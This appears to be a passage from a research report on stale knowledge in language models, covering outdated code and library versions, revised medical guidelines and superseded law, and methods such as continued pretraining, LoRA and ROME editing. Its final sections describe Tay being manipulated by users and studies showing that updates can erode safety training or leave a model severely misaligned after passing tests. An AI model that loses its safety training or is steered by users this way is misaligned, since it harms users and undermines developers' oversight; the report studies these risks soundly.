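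This is smallest at p = n_new / (n_old + n_new), so training pushes the model toward the proportions in the data.

In an invented example, a limit stands for ten years, and 20 new texts mention it each month. The government then changes the limit six months before the cutoff.

| Texts per month after the change | Old limit | New limit | Best value of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, as before | 2,400 | 120 | 0.05 |
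| 100, because the change is news | 2,400 | 600 | 0.20 |

Even if people wrote five times as much about the new limit, it would take two years to catch up with the old one, and longer if people kept copying the old one. Mentioning the year or "the new limit" in the question would help the model, because texts containing those words are mostly recent, but a question that looks timeless gives no such hint.

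Outdated rules accumulate in written records. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal question answering, examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7 percent cite law that has since been amended or repealed. Those decisions may have been correct when written, but a model trained on them learns from a lot of law that no longer applies. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes the same problem in program code, where training data mixes old and current ways of calling the same library.

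The evidence that frequency causes the errors is weaker. Cheng and colleagues found only a correlation between the number of copies of a Wikipedia version and how well models predict it. Their test of Pythia trained without the repeated documents comes closer to an experiment, but it covered whole pages, not single facts that had changed.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical guidelines, the recommendations that professional societies issue and revise. Accuracy fell gradually from older to newer guidelines instead of dropping at the training cutoff. The paper suggests that newer guidelines appear less often in the training data but does not test this.

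Another result from the same study doesn't fit a simple majority rule. When a question asked what an earlier edition of a guideline had recommended, models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate as on the current edition. If models always favored older text, they should have done well on these questions. But many of the current editions are years old, so text based on them may now be more common than text based on the earlier ones. A clean test would train copies of one model on different numbers of old and new statements and change nothing else, but none of these studies did that.

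### Software: old functions and unsafe versions

Most programs use libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. When a library's maintainers replace a function, they usually mark the old one as *deprecated* and later remove it. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a study in which 37.4 percent of the function calls that GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 270 changes that popular Python libraries made after December 2023, later than the cutoffs of the 11 models. They asked each model for example code and ran it with the library version that introduced the change. GPT-4o mini did best. Adding up the paper's counts gives the number of its examples that used the changed function and ran:

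- 153 of 270 with a short description of the change
- 195 with the full documentation as well
- 215 with the documentation and instructions to reason first and then check the code

Even with everything supplied, 55 examples still failed. Reverting to outdated code explains only some of these failures. Across all models, 195 examples did not reflect the change at all even with the most help, and only 16.4 percent of those used the old function. The study also had no comparison group of unchanged functions to show how often the same models write faulty code anyway. All 11 models are now old.

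A missing function often makes a program stop with an error message, which alerts the programmer, but a library version with a security flaw can install and run without any warning. For example, version 41.0.3 of a Python encryption library has seven publicly listed flaws and still installs normally.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten newer models 1,000 programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow and asked them to note a version next to each library. They then looked up each version in a public database of flaws. The table covers four models that nearly always named a version, and shows the share of tasks with at least one flawed version. The other models' figures are harder to interpret because the count seems to include libraries for which the model named no version and the test software picked the newest.

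| Model | No help | Told to avoid known flaws | Given a list of safer versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% |

Between 72 and 91 percent of the flaws, depending on the model, were public before the training cutoff, so the cutoff was not the main obstacle. The typical version a model chose was released 9 to 31 months before the model's cutoff. For some models, the researchers had only a self-reported cutoff, which tends to be too early, so the real lag may be longer. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation as above, that a version released years before the cutoff appears in far more code and documentation than a recent one.

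New releases have flaws too, so old versions are only part of the problem. In a second test, the models listed their libraries in a separate file. GPT-5.4 named a version for only 6 percent of them, so the test software installed the newest release of nearly all the others. Even so, 28.1 percent of the tasks contained a known flaw. The difference from the earlier 46.2 percent suggests that the model's preference for older versions added about 18 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the model wrote new code for the second test.

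Telling the models to avoid known flaws hardly helped, presumably because they could not connect a version number with its flaws. The list of safer versions removed most of the exposure. The remaining exposure came partly from libraries with no flawless release and partly from libraries the models added on their own. The list also made more code usable. On a separate set of tasks, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs that passed their tests rose from 7 to 46 percent, mainly because old versions often fail to install on newer releases of Python.

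A search tool is less reliable than a prepared list. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that got a task wrong even though it could look up the right function for the library version online.

### Medicine: revised guidelines

In 2024, the European Association of Urology's guideline told doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for certain patients with advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for that cancer. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to show why a model's outdated advice is hard to spot. A model that still recommends the drug can support its answer with evidence that was valid under the earlier guideline.

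Guan and colleagues built 721 multiple-choice questions from revisions like this. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two other plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 percent of the time, the superseded one 15.1 percent, and the two other wrong answers together only 2.9 percent. Random guessing would have produced the two other wrong answers twice as often as the superseded one, but GPT-5 chose them about a fifth as often, so most of its wrong choices look like outdated knowledge. The superseded recommendation may also have been more tempting than the other wrong answers because it came from a real guideline. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose the superseded recommendation 25.3 percent of the time.

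These questions name the guideline and its year. A patient asking whether a treatment is suitable won't name either, so the errors could be more common in ordinary use. Adding search tools changed the models' results by between −3 and +14 percent.

Giving a model the right guideline works much better than leaving it to search, but it doesn't remove every error. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revised recommendations. They gave the models each old recommendation with text from the new guideline and asked them to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 graded whether each answer recognized the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had changed.

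| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Even the best model gave a clinically incorrect answer 8.4 percent of the time when the new guideline was in the prompt. Most of these failures may have nothing to do with the training cutoff. In Qwen3-4B, the only model that Zeng and colleagues analyzed in this detail, 5.9 percent of the answers kept outdated content, which the model could have copied from the old recommendation, also in the prompt. More often, the answers left out a condition or got the strength of a recommendation wrong. When the researchers told the model to prioritize the revised evidence, outdated content fell to 4.3 percent and clinical correctness rose to 82.6 percent.

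### Law: superseded rules

Since January 1, 2025, a German tenant can object to a notice of termination by email. Before that, the objection needed a handwritten signature. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses this change for one of its 115 questions about German law, including tax law. Each question describes a case dated after November 1, 2024, and the right answer depends on an amendment that took effect after that date. The two models tested had earlier cutoffs.

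The researchers tested the models with no help, with web search, and with software that took the date of the case from the question and supplied only versions of the law valid on that date. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with those of a legal expert on a sample. The table shows how often each model got full marks for its conclusion and for applying the right version of the law.

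| Source of the law | ChatGPT-5.1: conclusion | ChatGPT-5.1: version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: conclusion | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40.0% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 5.2% |
| Web search | 47.0% | 16.5% | 63.5% | 55.7% |
| Law selected by date | 83.5% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 70.4% |

Many of the questions have only two answers, such as valid or invalid, so guessing would get about half of them right. Without help, both models did worse than that. Claude declined to answer 22 questions and got only 28 of the other 93 right, or 30 percent. Scores this far below chance would be expected if the models were confidently applying the old rule, and ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer.

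Supplying the right version of the law fixed most of the wrong conclusions, though 13 to 17 percent remained. The reasoning got full marks only about half the time. Web search helped Claude a lot but ChatGPT-5.1 very little.

Always using the newest law would cause a different error, because courts often judge a case by the rules in force when it happened. Before August 2017, for instance, German police needed a judge's order for a blood test on a suspected drunk driver unless waiting would have endangered the evidence. The legislature relaxed this rule that month. On 113 questions that required an older version of a law, the newer ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right conclusion 49.6 percent of the time without help, 46.9 percent with web search and 72.6 percent when given law selected by date.

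Finding the amendment is not always enough either. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that an amending law typically contains only the new wording, so someone has to combine it with the older text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites results in which models produced exactly the right combined text for 50 percent of single amendments and 21 percent of chains of amendments.

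### Wrong answers and actual injuries

These studies measured answers to test questions, and none documents a person who was injured or lost money because a model's knowledge was out of date. No tenant lost a home because of the answers in the German study, for example. Wang and colleagues counted known flaws, not attacks, and an attacker can exploit a flaw only if the program uses the affected part of the library. Two clinicians who reviewed a sample for Zeng and colleagues judged 61 of 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect, but no patient received those treatments.

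The studies did not look for harm, so they don't show that none has occurred. Harm would also be hard to trace. A medical record may show which drug a patient received without showing that a chatbot suggested it, let alone that the suggestion came from an outdated guideline.

Someone may catch a mistake before it does damage. A pharmacist can question a prescription, opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the current law, and many companies scan their software for unsafe versions. But OpenAI's support staff confirmed to Wang and colleagues that its models had no built-in check for known flaws in the versions they suggested, so the programmer has to arrange one.

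The error rates are also much higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose questions where the rule had changed. Most rules don't change in a given year. *NitiBench+* rechecked an earlier Thai test based on the laws of 2024 and found that 2.3 percent of its citations were outdated two years later. If 2.3 percent of all legal questions concerned a changed rule, and a model got 60 percent of those wrong, as ChatGPT-5.1 did without help, outdated knowledge would make about 1.4 percent of its answers wrong, or 14,000 in every million.

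### People and textbooks are out of date too

Doctors, lawyers and programmers also rely on things they learned years ago. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22 percent of the deprecated functions in their code. Models learned many of their outdated habits from such code. None of the studies above tested professionals working from memory on the same questions, so the studies can't show that models are more out of date than the people they advise.

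Readers can tell a textbook's age more easily than a model's. A tax guide has a year on its cover, so a reader who finds a ten-year-old copy knows to check the rates, but a model's answer has no date on it. The developer's declared cutoff is a poor substitute, because the effective cutoff for a subject can be earlier. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, without realizing that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

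Neither a model nor a colleague puts a date on advice given from memory, but one can ask the colleague when they last handled such a case. Models are unreliable when asked how old their knowledge is, as their self-reported cutoffs show. If a model searches and cites a dated page, the user can check the date there.

The other difference is how many people receive the same error at once. When the models in Wang and colleagues' study named a version of "requests", a popular library for fetching web pages, they named version 2.31.0, which has a known flaw, 75 percent of the time. At least nine of the ten models suggested it. A programmer who also asked a second company's model would probably have got the same unsafe version.

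Suppose two advisers are each wrong about a rule 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so a second opinion catches nearly every mistake. If both learned the same outdated rule from the same texts, they will be wrong together 5 percent of the time, and a second opinion catches none of these mistakes. Real models fall somewhere in between.

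Textbooks and popular answers on programming forums can also spread errors widely. But people usually consult different books, editions and colleagues, while a few models now answer questions for a very large number of people. Having so many people rely on the same few models also makes errors easier to correct. Once someone has noticed a problem, a company can add a list of safe library versions to its coding assistant and protect all of its users the same day, while a publisher can't recall every old copy of a textbook.

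## Can new facts be written into the weights?

Putting a list of safe library versions in a coding assistant's context corrects its answers, but the model's weights still favor the unsafe versions. If a developer could correct the weights, the model would name the right version even without a list or a search tool. Developers have four main ways to try this.

| Method | What changes in the weights | Cost | What the model gains | What it may lose |
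|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | All of them, from a random start | Highest: the whole of pretraining and every later stage | Old and new knowledge, learned together | Behavior that customers relied on in the old model |
| Continued pretraining on recent text | All of them, from their current values | Much lower per update, plus some repetition of later stages | Broad knowledge of a new period | Older knowledge, unless the developer mixes in old text |
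| Fine-tuning on new facts | All of them, or a small set added for the purpose | Low: a few dozen examples per fact | The chosen facts | Facts learned earlier, and general skills |
| Editing single facts | One or a few layers | Lowest: a short calculation per fact | One fact | Consistency with related facts |

With all four, the developer can no longer rely on its earlier tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers this a bigger drawback of updating a deployed model than the computing time.

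### Why learning new text damages old knowledge

Every training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error on the text in the current batch. Let g_new be the gradient of that error, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the error rises as the weight increases. Let g_old be the same list for text the model learned earlier. For a small step of size η,

change in error on new text ≈ −η (g_new · g_new)

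change in error on old text ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. A list multiplied by itself this way gives a positive sum, so the error on the new text falls. But g_old · g_new can be negative, and when it is, the error on the old text rises. In an invented model with two weights, let g_new = (2, 1), g_old = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1.

| Text in the batch | Average gradient | Change in error on new text | Change in error on old text |
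|---|---|---|---|
| New only | (2, 1) | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Half new, half old | (0.5, 1) | −0.2 | −0.05 |

Lowering the first weight reduces the error on the new text but increases it on the old text. If the batch contains only new text, the training program never measures that increase, and over thousands of steps it becomes catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in old text, which researchers call *replay*, reduces both errors, but the model learns the new text more slowly.

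AI companies use this remedy, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, but it gets harder as a model learns more. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the stock of old data keeps growing, and that a developer has to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions as well as its knowledge from pretraining.

### Eleven years of web crawls

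*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of continued pretraining. The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024, as if each release had just come out. They started each model on 110 billion tokens from May 2013. In the longer runs, they then made 113 updates of about 2.9 billion tokens each, for a total of 440 billion. For comparison, they also trained seven models from scratch, with cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the text available by its cutoff. Together these seven took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many.

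The best general recipe took half of each update's text from the newest month and half from earlier months, and reduced the maximum step size with each update. The table shows how far each method's perplexity was above or below that of a model trained from scratch on text through July 2024. Lower is better. The percentages are converted from differences in logarithms. The last three columns use documentation and questions from about the same time as the model's newest training data.

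| Method | Web text, earlier months | Web text, newest month | PyTorch manual | NumPy manual | Mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | −0.2% | +7.3% | +3.0% |
| Half old text, shrinking steps | −0.2% | +1.6% | +7.3% | +4.0% | −1.9% |
| New model every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +5.9% | +0.8% | −2.8% |

On general web text from earlier months, continued pretraining with replay did as well as retraining every two years. It did better on the newest month, since a model replaced every two years is often out of date. Replay was essential to these results. Another method, which slows changes to the weights that matter most for older text, left perplexity on earlier months 5.7 percent above the reference, while replay alone reduced the gap to 0.7 percent.

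Continued pretraining saves compute only if the developer would otherwise retrain from scratch repeatedly. The from-scratch model that covers the whole period was trained on about 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continued run, so a developer who needs a current model only once would use less compute by starting over.

Li and colleagues found no method that beat retraining on every test. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a decades-old Python library, but it hurt with PyTorch, a fast-changing library from 2016, because much of the old text predates it. A developer would need different mixtures of old and new text for different subjects, but a general web crawl is not sorted by subject. On 22 general tests, the recipe in the table averaged 49.3 percent, and the model trained from scratch averaged 50.6 percent.

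The study also mostly measured how well models predict text and did not include SFT, so we can't infer from it how often an updated chatbot would answer a question correctly. Models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia facts best after training on crawls from years later, which suggests that the chatbot would be weakest on the newest facts. The delay fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that new crawls contain a lot of old text.

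### Fine-tuning on a few facts

A developer who wants to add particular facts can fine-tune on examples of them. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)* keeps those weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the addition could be the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, so training would set about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Transformer reports that Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way.

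O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, merging each LoRA addition into the weights before training the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested the model on questions it had not seen, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

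When the training data repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the final model correctly answered 1 percent of the questions about the first nineteen facts. Using 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge, raised this to 46 percent. The original model reached 91 percent with the fact in its prompt, although its answers were graded more leniently.

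The researchers then taught the model one fact, followed by ten others, to find out whose examples mattered. The table gives the share of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

| Training for the original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether a model could still recall a fact depended on how the researchers taught the facts that came afterward, and teaching the original fact well did not protect it. Much of the forgotten knowledge was still in the weights. In 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69 percent of the rise in the statement's log-probability from training. Perhaps repeating one sentence narrows the way a model answers any question, while varied examples preserve its ability to answer.

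Even with the better method, the model could no longer use about half the facts after learning only twenty. But the model was small, and most of the invented facts contradicted what it had already learned, so ordinary news might be easier to retain. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports a better result from embedding new facts in stories and training on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Over five successive batches, performance on earlier batches fell only modestly, and the score on a general knowledge test did not fall. Both studies suggest that a developer has to supply many uses of a fact, not just the fact itself.

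### Editing one fact with ROME

Knowledge editing is an attempt to change the weights that hold a particular fact directly, without training on examples. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for those weights in GPT-2 XL. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and added random noise to its representation of the subject, which made the right answer less likely. Then they restored the model's internal states one at a time. Apart from states just before the answer, the states that most raised the probability of the right answer were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

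Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats part of one such layer as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that represents a subject, and a value is a list that carries what the model recalls about it. The layer's weight matrix W turns a key k into its value, v = Wk. To change one fact, ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns the new value for one key and disturbs all other keys as little as possible:

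minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- K is a matrix with the other keys as its columns, and V holds their values.
- k\* is the key of the subject to edit, and v\* is its new value.
- C measures how heavily the other keys use each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text.
- Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that Ŵk\* comes out as exactly v\*.
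- ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse of a matrix.

The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it has rank one. The researchers get k\* by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random openings. They find v\* by searching for a list of numbers that makes the model give the new answer but hardly changes how it continues "[subject] is a".

Suppose an engineer wants to replace Mayor Osei with Mayor Lind in a model's knowledge of the invented town. Let each key have two numbers, one for being a town and one for being related to this town. Each value also has two numbers, one for Osei and one for Lind. The layer also stores nine other towns and a local football club that Osei owns.

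1. The matrix W has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The town's key is k\* = (1, 1), so Wk\* = (1, 0), which means Osei.
2. Nine of the other keys are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1), so C has the rows (9, 0) and (0, 1), and C⁻¹k\* = (1/9, 1).
3. The new value is v\* = (0, 1), so v\* − Wk\* = (−1, 1). Dividing by 1/9 + 1 gives Λ = (−0.9, 0.9).
4. The added matrix has the rows (−0.1, −0.9) and (0.1, 0.9), so Ŵ has the rows (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

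| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Each of the nine other towns | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| The football club | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) |

The town now has Lind as mayor, and the values for the nine other towns have barely changed. Each number in them moved by 0.1, but would have moved by 0.5 if the engineer had left C out of the formula. However, the club now points to Lind too, although Osei still owns it. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to keep subjects apart.

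Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, so that the model could not have learned them beforehand. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4 percent of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was still more probable 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that figure to 40.4 percent. They presented ROME as a way to study how models store facts and said it was not meant for large-scale updating.

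### Why an edit is not a change of belief

A person who learns that Lind is mayor can work out that Osei no longer runs the town's council meetings. ROME's formula has no step for this and is designed to keep every other key's value unchanged, including values that depended on the old fact. It also doesn't cover the same fact in reverse. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so an engineer has to edit both. Attempts to edit a model's current year similarly changed either the stated year or the implied year, but not both.

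Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the other changes that an edit should cause *ripple effects*. They tested only edits that had worked, and only with related facts that the model could recall before the edit. The table shows four of their six tests, illustrated with an invented sibling for the musician Prince, along with ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2.

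| What should happen after the edit | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences change | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling | 26.5% |
| The model can combine the new fact with facts about the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings include the new sibling's | 37.9% |
| The model can reach the new fact through another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has a new sibling | 37.7% |
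| Unrelated facts about the subject stay the same | Prince has the same mother | 37.6% |

Average accuracy on all six tests ranged from 38 to 66 percent across the models and editing methods. An easy test raises those averages: its question uses another name for the same person, such as Prince Rogers Nelson for Prince. In at least 68 percent of the failures that the researchers examined by hand, the edit had damaged related knowledge, and the model gave a wrong or evasive answer instead of its old one.

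Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing it into the weights. It outscored ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. Even with the fact in its prompt, GPT-3 got only 31 to 69 percent of the logical consequences right, partly because it often declined to answer.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 of the same edits on versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 for comparison. Unrelated facts about the edited subject survived only 41 to 65 percent of the time, although the samples were small. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical consequences as the hardest kind of ripple effect. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) found that edits can also alter facts in distant subjects and introduce new false statements. It offers a way to predict where this will happen, which would help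 an engineer decide what to retest but does not prevent the damage.

### Half a million changes

Keeping a model current would take many edits. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024. They turned the additions and changes into 506,035 questions with answers, or about 3,350 per day.

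On Llama 2 7B, ROME and two related methods broke the model within a few hundred edits. WISE, a method designed for long sequences of edits, did not break it, but within 10,000 edits the model was no better at answering the new questions than before editing. Plain LoRA fine-tuning held up for roughly the first 100,000 changes and then declined. Blending each new LoRA addition with the previous one, instead of replacing it, delayed the decline.

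Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that repeated edits do such harm partly because each one pushes the model too hard toward the new statement. They also found that the numbers in the edited matrix keep growing until that layer outweighs the others. By stopping each edit earlier and limiting the growth, they made 10,000 edits in a row with no loss on other tasks. That is a large improvement over a few hundred, but it covers only about three days at the rate in Wikidata. The result also doesn't establish that the model draws the right conclusions from those facts.

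Retrieval did much better in the study by Thede and colleagues. They stored the questions and answers outside the model and had software fetch the two closest matches for each new question. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the stored questions, which only required copying, and 78.6 percent on reworded ones. Answering took at most twice as long. But retrieval hardly helped with questions that combined two new facts, because the software found both facts only 10 percent of the time. A model that can search again after reading the first result might do better, but this study didn't test one.

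*UniEdit* (2025) also found that editors with a retrieval step were the most robust over long sequences of edits, although one of them, GRACE, rarely recognized a reworded question.

### Models that learn during use

Some researchers want models to keep learning after release. One approach is to restrict which weights a new fact can touch. Lin and colleagues replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, of which the model consults only a small number for each token. Before training on a new fact, their software gives every slot a score:

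score = (slot's share of all lookups in this batch) × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1))

A slot's score is its share of the lookups multiplied by ln((B + 1)/(b + 1)), where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that accounts for 2 percent of the lookups and appears in 900 ordinary batches would score 0.02 × ln(1,001/901), about 0.002. A slot that accounts for only 1 percent but appears in just 4 ordinary batches would score 0.01 × ln(1,001/5), about 0.053. The software trains the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else, so the widely used slot would probably stay unchanged.

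After learning 1,000 trivia facts this way, the model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 71 percent with LoRA and 89 percent with full fine-tuning. Neither alternative taught the model more of the new facts. The memory layers had to be part of the model from pretraining, which would rule out existing models without them. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) has since added memory layers to already pretrained models, and also reports little forgetting. Neither result shows whether the method would work at the size of a leading commercial model or for hundreds of thousands of facts.

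In other work, the model helps produce its own training. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose where in its weights to write each incoming document. The reward rises when the model learns the new document and falls when it forgets earlier ones, and the model must later answer without the documents. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) uses unlabeled problems instead of documents. It creates many slightly altered copies of a model, has them answer the problems, and trains the model toward the answers they agree on.

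Agreement among copies of a model can improve its reasoning, but it can't supply recent facts, such as who won last week's election. Copies with the same training cutoff may all agree that Osei is still mayor. As with search, someone still has to find and check a current document.

In *test-time training*, software updates some of the weights while the model handles a request. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes versions that compress a long text into temporary weights as the model reads it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on this kind of training and mentions proposals for a periodic "sleep" phase, which moves what the model has learned from its context into lasting weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares changing the context with changing the weights and suggests combining them, because reinforcement learning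 can improve how an agent uses its saved experience.

None of this seems to have reached the main commercial chatbots. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) notes that most AI systems stay the same after deployment, and the analysis firm S&P Global (2026) writes that most deployed systems do not update their weights while answering. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta update models in separate steps, with training and testing before each release.

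These accounts come from outside the companies, and none documents a leading developer continuously updating a deployed model's weights. The Oxford group adds that companies disclose little about how often they change their models, so a user could not easily tell whether a model gets frequent small updates or none. Even if continuous learning works, it may not be desirable.

### What to put in the weights and what to look up

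Training a new model suits a broad update, including subjects where many small things have changed. Continued pretraining suits developers who need such an update more often than they can train from scratch, and who have kept the old text to mix in. Fine-tuning is reasonable for a limited body of knowledge that people use constantly and that rarely changes, such as a company's terminology, provided that someone writes varied examples. Editing is most useful for research, and perhaps for correcting a few isolated facts in a model that has to run without outside documents.

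For last week's news, search has practical advantages over all of these methods. A model can use a page as soon as a search engine has indexed it, and the publisher can correct errors without anyone retraining the model. Search also leaves the tested weights unchanged and can give the user a dated source to check.

A model that can search still needs updated weights, because it may not look up a question if it remembers an outdated answer. Updating the weights leaves it with fewer outdated answers, and search covers changes since the cutoff.

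## Is a model that cannot learn safer than one that can?

If a chatbot with fixed weights gives someone dangerous advice, its developer can load the same weights, supply the same context and settings, and usually reproduce the fault. If the weights had changed overnight, the developer would first need a saved copy of the version that made the mistake. With fixed weights, earlier safety tests still apply to the weights people are using, and a user who talks the model into bad behavior does not change the weights that everyone else uses.

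A developer can also withdraw a faulty version if it runs the model on its own servers. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, for example, though not because of a fault. Withdrawal doesn't work once people have downloaded the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can recall every copy of a published model.

### What happened to Tay

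Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on Twitter in March 2016, is a well-known example of the risk of letting the public teach a machine. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, including praise for Hitler. Microsoft took it offline and apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

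Tay is weaker evidence against learning than it seems. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), users found that Tay would post any message they put after the words "repeat after me". A program can copy a sentence without learning anything, so this feature would have caused trouble even if Tay's weights were fixed. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive posts of its own, which sounds more like learning. But neither article gives the number of posts of each kind or establishes whether any weights changed.

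### Does safety training survive an update?

Current models refuse harmful requests because the later stages of training adjusted their weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that continual learning changes those same weights, so a model could forget its safety training just as it forgets facts.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reviews evidence that further training can make a model less safe. In earlier studies, fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could compromise a model's safety training, and fine-tuning on ordinary collections of instructions and answers also weakened it. One explanation is that a model tends to drift back toward what it learned in pretraining, which used far more text than safety training did. Another is that a model stays safe only while its weights remain within a certain region, and its safety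 collapses suddenly at the edge. If so, a model could stay safe through many small updates and then fail after one more.

Developers can reduce the damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested methods from continual learning research while fine-tuning three models for mathematics, sentiment classification and programming. The methods largely preserved the safety training, even when the new data contained harmful examples. The best, DER, stores earlier examples and trains the model to keep responding to them as it did before. But the three models were small and are now old, and the study covered only a few fine-tuning tasks, which are much less demanding than years of frequent updates.

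Developers have to test a model after each update as well as before it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows that a model can pass standard safety tests and then become severely misaligned after a single harmless update, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. Even a small risk per update adds up. If each nightly update had a 0.1 percent chance of seriously damaging a model's safety training, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 percent.

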